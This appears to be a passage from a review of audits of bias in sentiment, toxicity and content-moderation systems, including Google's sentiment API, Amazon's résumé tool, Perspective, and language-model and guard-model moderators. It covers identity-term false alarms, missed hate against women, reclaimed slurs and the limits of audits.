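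Other outlets published slightly different figures. Engadget's *Google's sentiment analysis API is just as biased as humans* (2017) reported scores of 0 for "I'm straight", −0.2 for "I'm gay" and −0.4 for "I'm homosexual". PinkNews' *Google’s new artificial intelligence bot thinks gay people are bad* also reported −0.4 for "I'm homosexual", but 0.1 for "I'm straight". The outlets may have used different versions of the service or tested it on different days.

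Google apologised and promised to correct "this specific case" and build more inclusive algorithms. It did not dispute the scores. The examples are good evidence that the service relied on some identity terms, because a sentence as short as "I'm homosexual" contains almost nothing else that could explain a negative score.

These examples don't show how common the problem was or how much it mattered in a full-length review, where other words also express an opinion. The journalist looked for more examples after noticing odd scores, and nobody counted the identity terms that made no difference. "Homosexual" is also a more clinical word than "straight", which may explain part of the gap. "I'm gay" is a closer match for "I'm straight", and its score was only half as negative as the one for "homosexual".

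Google's correction may have been narrow. When Ungless and colleagues tested the service for their 2023 study, "gay" did not affect its score, but rarer terms such as "demisexual" still did.

### Disability terms

Venkit, Srinath and Wilson (2023), in *Automated Ableism*, tested six sentiment and toxicity tools for bias against disabled people. They wrote ten templates, such as "I have a [group] friend", and filled the slot with clinical terms such as "hearing loss", everyday terms such as "deaf" and "blind", terms for people without disabilities such as "neurotypical", and common adjectives such as "new" and "big". The full set had 1,920 sentences, including 420 control sentences that contained none of these terms.

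The table shows how much each kind of term changed the average score compared with sentences without it. A negative number means more negative sentiment for the first four tools, and a positive number means higher toxicity for the two versions of Toxic-BERT.

| Tool | Clinical terms | Everyday terms | Terms for non-disabled people | Common adjectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | −0.04 | −0.02 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
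| VADER | −0.25 | −0.05 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| TextBlob | 0.00 | −0.21 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| DistilBERT | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Toxic-BERT (original) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Toxic-BERT ("unbiased") | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

*Trained AI models exhibit learned disability bias, IST researchers say* (Fetzer, 2023) quotes Venkit as saying that all the models showed significant bias against disability. The evidence is convincing for TextBlob, which scored "My neighbour is a tall person" at 0 and the same sentence with "blind" instead of "tall" at −0.50. The evidence is thin for Google, the only commercial service of the six models. Clinical terms had a statistically significant effect on Google's score, but common adjectives lowered it slightly more.

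Venkit and colleagues also put the terms into sentences from Reddit and Twitter. Google's average score for these sentences was −0.09 with clinical terms and −0.01 with terms for people without disabilities, which is somewhat stronger evidence of bias.

Some of the clinical terms contain words that are negative in other contexts, such as "loss", "deficit" and "disorder", and "depression" is also an everyday word for misery. This may explain why clinical terms had such a strong effect on the scores from VADER, which looks up words in a list, while "deaf" and "blind" had so little.

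### Amazon's résumé tool

Some evidence about company systems comes from insiders. In the Reuters report *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, Dastin (2018) described an experimental Amazon program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. The report relied on five anonymous people familiar with the project.

Amazon's team began work on the tool in 2014 and built 500 models for different jobs and locations. The models learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés that the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015, Amazon had realised that the tool did not treat men and women equally for technical jobs. It marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that were more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed"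 and "captured".

Amazon edited the models to ignore the terms it had identified, but Dastin's sources said the models might still discriminate in other ways. *Bias in Bios* later found the same problem in occupation classifiers, which kept much of their gender gap after researchers deleted names and pronouns.

Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. Besides showing gender bias, the tool often recommended unqualified people, and its results were almost random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but it did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

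The evidence on Amazon's résumé-rating models comes from a news report, and nobody outside Amazon can rerun the test. The report gives no scores, so the word "women's" might have lowered an applicant's rating by a tenth of a star or by two stars. It also does not explain how the team separated the effect of the word from that of the rest of the résumé. But the report's sources knew what data the models had learned from, which an outside auditor would not have known.

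Auditing hiring systems from outside could also carry a legal risk. At the time of the report, the American Civil Liberties Union was challenging a law that allowed the prosecution of researchers and journalists who tested hiring websites for discrimination.

### How Perspective became a standard

The toxicity service Perspective has a much longer public record. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, launched it in 2017 and offered it for free, eventually in 18 languages. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times.

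*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Eighteen critiqued it, and the table shows what the other 223 used it for.

| Use | Papers |
|---|---|
| Comparing it with other classifiers | 83 |
| Grading the output of language models | 61 |
| Studying online discussions | 50 |
| Filtering training text for language models | 29 |

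In the last of these uses, developers remove text that Perspective rates as toxic before training a language model on the rest. If the service wrongly flags harmless comments about gay people, the training data contains fewer ordinary uses of the word "gay". When developers also grade the finished model with Perspective, a model that avoids mentioning gay people may get a better score, so the test doesn't expose the error. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence for this loop is qualitative, and they did not measure how much bias each step adds.

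Many researchers treated a text as toxic if its score passed a fixed threshold, often 0.7, but the share of texts with a given score that are toxic depends on how common toxic texts are. Jigsaw adjusted the scores to a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose that 70% of texts with a score of 0.7 in such a collection are toxic, which makes the odds 7 to 3. On a website where 8% of comments are toxic, as in Civil Comments, the odds would be (7/3) × (0.08/0.92) ≈ 0.20, if the scores within the toxic and harmless groups are distributed as before. About 17% of comments with a score of 0.7 would then be toxic.

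### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained Perspective from time to time without publishing a full list of changes or letting users choose a version. Updating a toxicity classifier makes sense because people invent new slurs and coded insults, but the updates made old and new results hard to compare.

Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Pozzobon and colleagues that used a later version of Perspective to rescore RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence openings for testing whether language models produce toxic text. About 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 changed the other way. The number labelled toxic fell by 49%, which implies that there were originally about 20,000.

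Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used benchmark. A language model tested after an update could therefore appear less toxic than one tested before it, even if both had written identical text.

### Biases that outsiders could measure but not explain

The best-known error of Jigsaw's Perspective was giving high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". Jigsaw published the problem itself and ran a public competition to reduce it. Hartmann and colleagues call such steps rare among commercial providers. Their review also cites evidence that Perspective disproportionately flagged LGBTQIA+ content, reclaimed slurs and African American English, while often missing hate against marginalised groups.

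German texts also received higher toxicity scores than comparable texts in other languages. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97.

The review concludes that outsiders could measure these disparities but not explain them, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training texts or exactly how. If Perspective flags too many comments in African American English, the annotators may have misread the dialect, their instructions may have been poor, or the training data may have contained too few harmless examples. These causes would produce similar scores but need different remedies.

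Jigsaw's own researchers, such as Dixon and colleagues, could go further because they had the training comments and could retrain a classifier.

Jigsaw published Perspective's training data, model descriptions and bias tests, so researchers had more to criticise. Hartmann and colleagues warn that the amount of criticism does not mean Perspective was worse than services that outsiders can't inspect.

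Perspective will close on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites lower demand for a separate tool of this kind and says that Jigsaw will not help users move to another service. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers will be able to study those scores, but no longer change a word in a text and see how the score changes.

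### Five commercial services compared

An earlier audit by some of the same researchers, *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), compared Perspective with four competitors. The researchers sent more than five million queries to the five services between March and August 2024. The table shows results for Civil Comments and for ToxiGen, a collection of mostly machine-written statements about groups, where the hate is often implicit. Half the texts in each test were hateful or toxic.

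| Service | Civil Comments: harmless texts flagged | Civil Comments: harmful texts missed | ToxiGen: harmless texts flagged | ToxiGen: harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

The 33.2% figure for harmful texts that OpenAI missed looks wrong. OpenAI's published accuracy on ToxiGen is 70.3%, which would mean it missed about 54% of them.

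Perspective flagged the fewest harmless texts in both datasets but missed three quarters of the harmful ones in ToxiGen. Its AUC there was 0.83, so it usually scored harmful texts above harmless ones, but seldom high enough to pass the threshold. A website could catch more harmful texts by lowering the threshold, but it would also flag more harmless ones. Perspective had an advantage on Civil Comments because Jigsaw's researchers had created that dataset.

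To test identity terms directly, Hartmann and colleagues compared 25,738 pairs of template sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. In each pair, a term for a minority in one sentence was replaced with a term for a majority group in the other. LGBTQIA+ terms raised scores the most in every service. The average increase was 0.24 for "gay" but 0.05 for the broader LGBTQ+ label. OpenAI's service seemed the least biased overall. Terms for Latino people often lowered scores.

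The swap tests and the error rates sometimes gave different results. Google's service flagged many harmless texts about Muslims, but Muslim identity terms did not raise its scores much in the paired sentences. The researchers suggest that related words such as "Islam" may have caused the false positives.

They also examined the services' errors with SHAP, a method that hides different combinations of words and averages each word's effect on the score. Of the 50 words or groups of similar words that contributed most to Google's false alarms on ToxiGen, 26 were identity terms. Two researchers then read a sample of false alarms from all five services and recorded a likely cause for each. An identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence accounted for 27% of the recorded causes for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google, 15% for OpenAI and 6% for Perspective.

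These percentages are rough because the readers saw the words SHAP highlighted before choosing a cause. The swaps are better evidence that identity terms raise scores.

### Language models as moderators

Many companies now use language models to moderate text. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested general-purpose models on about 1,400 texts, roughly half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

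| Model | Harmless texts flagged | Harmful texts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.8% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 40.3% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 27.2% | 7.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 18.6% | 8.7% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 9.8% | 54.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 9.7% | 19.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 5.7% | 24.9% |

Models with fewer false alarms tended to miss more harmful texts, but Qwen did better than Mistral on both measures, and GPT-5.4 mini did better than OLMo on both. Most of these are small models that newer ones have since outperformed.

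One harmless text describes coming out to one's parents as hard but freeing. Llama and Mistral flagged it, while Gemma did not. This is weak evidence that the mention of identity caused the error, because Llama flagged most harmless texts on any subject. OLMo, which flagged few texts, missed the statement "disabled children should not be allowed in public schools". Hu did not report error rates by group, so the overall figures can't show whether any model relied on identity terms.

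Small changes to the prompt can also affect the balance between false alarms and missed harm. Each model had to answer "A" to flag a text or "B" to leave it. When Hu swapped the letters in 12 tests, four results switched from mostly one error to mostly the other. All four came from Gemma and OLMo.

Guard models, which developers train for moderation, had fewer false alarms than the average general-purpose model. But on six of the benchmarks, Llama Guard 3 missed 34.5% of harmful texts and ShieldGemma missed 50.2%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so many of the texts it missed were outside its scope.

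### Harmless mentions and missed hate against women

More recent language models seldom flag harmless mentions of groups, but some still miss hate against women. *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, which reports September 2026 tests of four such models on HateCheck, also gives each group's excess error. This is the group's error rate minus the average for the other six groups on the same templates. If a model misses 10% of hateful sentences about one group and an average of 2% of matching sentences about the others, the excess is 8 percentage points.

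One model, GLM, flagged 10.4% of harmless texts about black people, compared with at most 3.6% for any other group. This gap overstates any bias against texts about black people, because HateCheck includes reclaimed slurs for only some groups, and these accounted for 8 of GLM's 13 false alarms about black people. On the templates that all groups share, the excess fell to 3.6 points, only slightly more than its margin of error.

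The gap in missed hate speech remained when the models were tested on the same templates for each group. The miss rate was higher for sentences about women, by 8.3 points for the model Hy4, 4.4 for DeepSeek and 1.6 for GLM. Hy4 labelled "Women are just so sickening" as harmless but labelled the same sentence as hateful when it named any of the other groups.

Some of the swaps may have changed the correct answer. "Woman" is an ordinary way to refer to an individual, so a threat against "that woman" may have nothing to do with her sex. A writer who says "that trans person" has chosen to mention a detail that most writers would leave out, which makes a hateful motive more likely. This objection does not apply to "Women are just so sickening", which is about the whole group.

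The models also had to explain their answers. In 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed hate against women, it described the sentence as personal or denied that it targeted a group, but identified an attack on a protected group when the same sentence named a different target. These explanations may not reflect how the model reached its answers, so they are better evidence of inconsistency than of its cause.

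Adding HateCheck's definition of hate speech to the prompt did not solve the problem, even though the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. The excess for women fell to 6.7 points for Hy4 and 2.6 for DeepSeek, but these changes are small and could be due to chance. The definition does not mention immigration status, and Hy4's excess for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points.

### Reclaimed slurs

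Reclaimed slurs still often cause false alarms. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested four general-purpose language models, four moderation systems and Perspective on 300 posts that each contained one of three slurs. At least five people from the relevant community had judged each post, and the majority considered the slur reclaimed in about 59% of the posts.

A system that labeled every post "reclaimed" would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation service did better, and only when the prompt defined reclaimed and derogatory use. Results were worst for the n-word. The guard model WildGuard flagged every reclaimed post, but its developers had designed it mainly for chatbot conversations, not social media.

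The comparison put the systems at a disadvantage. The annotators were asked to assume that the author belonged to the group, but a moderation system that receives only the post does not have this information.

Chance and Chang also told ShieldGemma that reclaimed language did not break its rules. This lowered the average violation probability the model assigned to reclaimed posts by 0.13, which reduced false alarms. It also lowered the average for derogatory posts by 0.06, which increased the risk of missing real abuse.

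Whether a post is flagged can also depend on which system a website uses. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compared three guard models using kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.60 between MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, but only 0.34 and 0.30 between Llama Guard and each of the other two. The guards have different policies, and Llama Guard's gives more weight to privacy and intellectual property.

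### How long an audit stays valid

An audit tests the system people use, including any filters or corrections the company has added, so it gives more direct evidence of current harm than an experiment on a research model. But its results may no longer apply after the next update.

Hartmann and colleagues ran their main tests in spring 2024, repeated them that summer and got consistent results. These results are weak evidence about the same services in late 2026, because three of the five did not disclose the date of their model, and OpenAI now offers its moderation model under the name "omni-moderation-latest", which can refer to a different model after an update.

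Regular testing can detect such changes. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) describes a 2025 project called AI Watchman, which tracks what language models refuse to discuss and detects unannounced policy changes. Sending a fixed set of matched pairs to a moderation service every month would detect changes in how it treats identity terms. If the service suddenly began treating "gay" and "straight" more alike, the auditor would know roughly when it changed, but not whether the company had retrained it or told it to ignore those two words. Testing rarer terms such as "demisexual" could help distinguish a broad improvement from a short list of exceptions.
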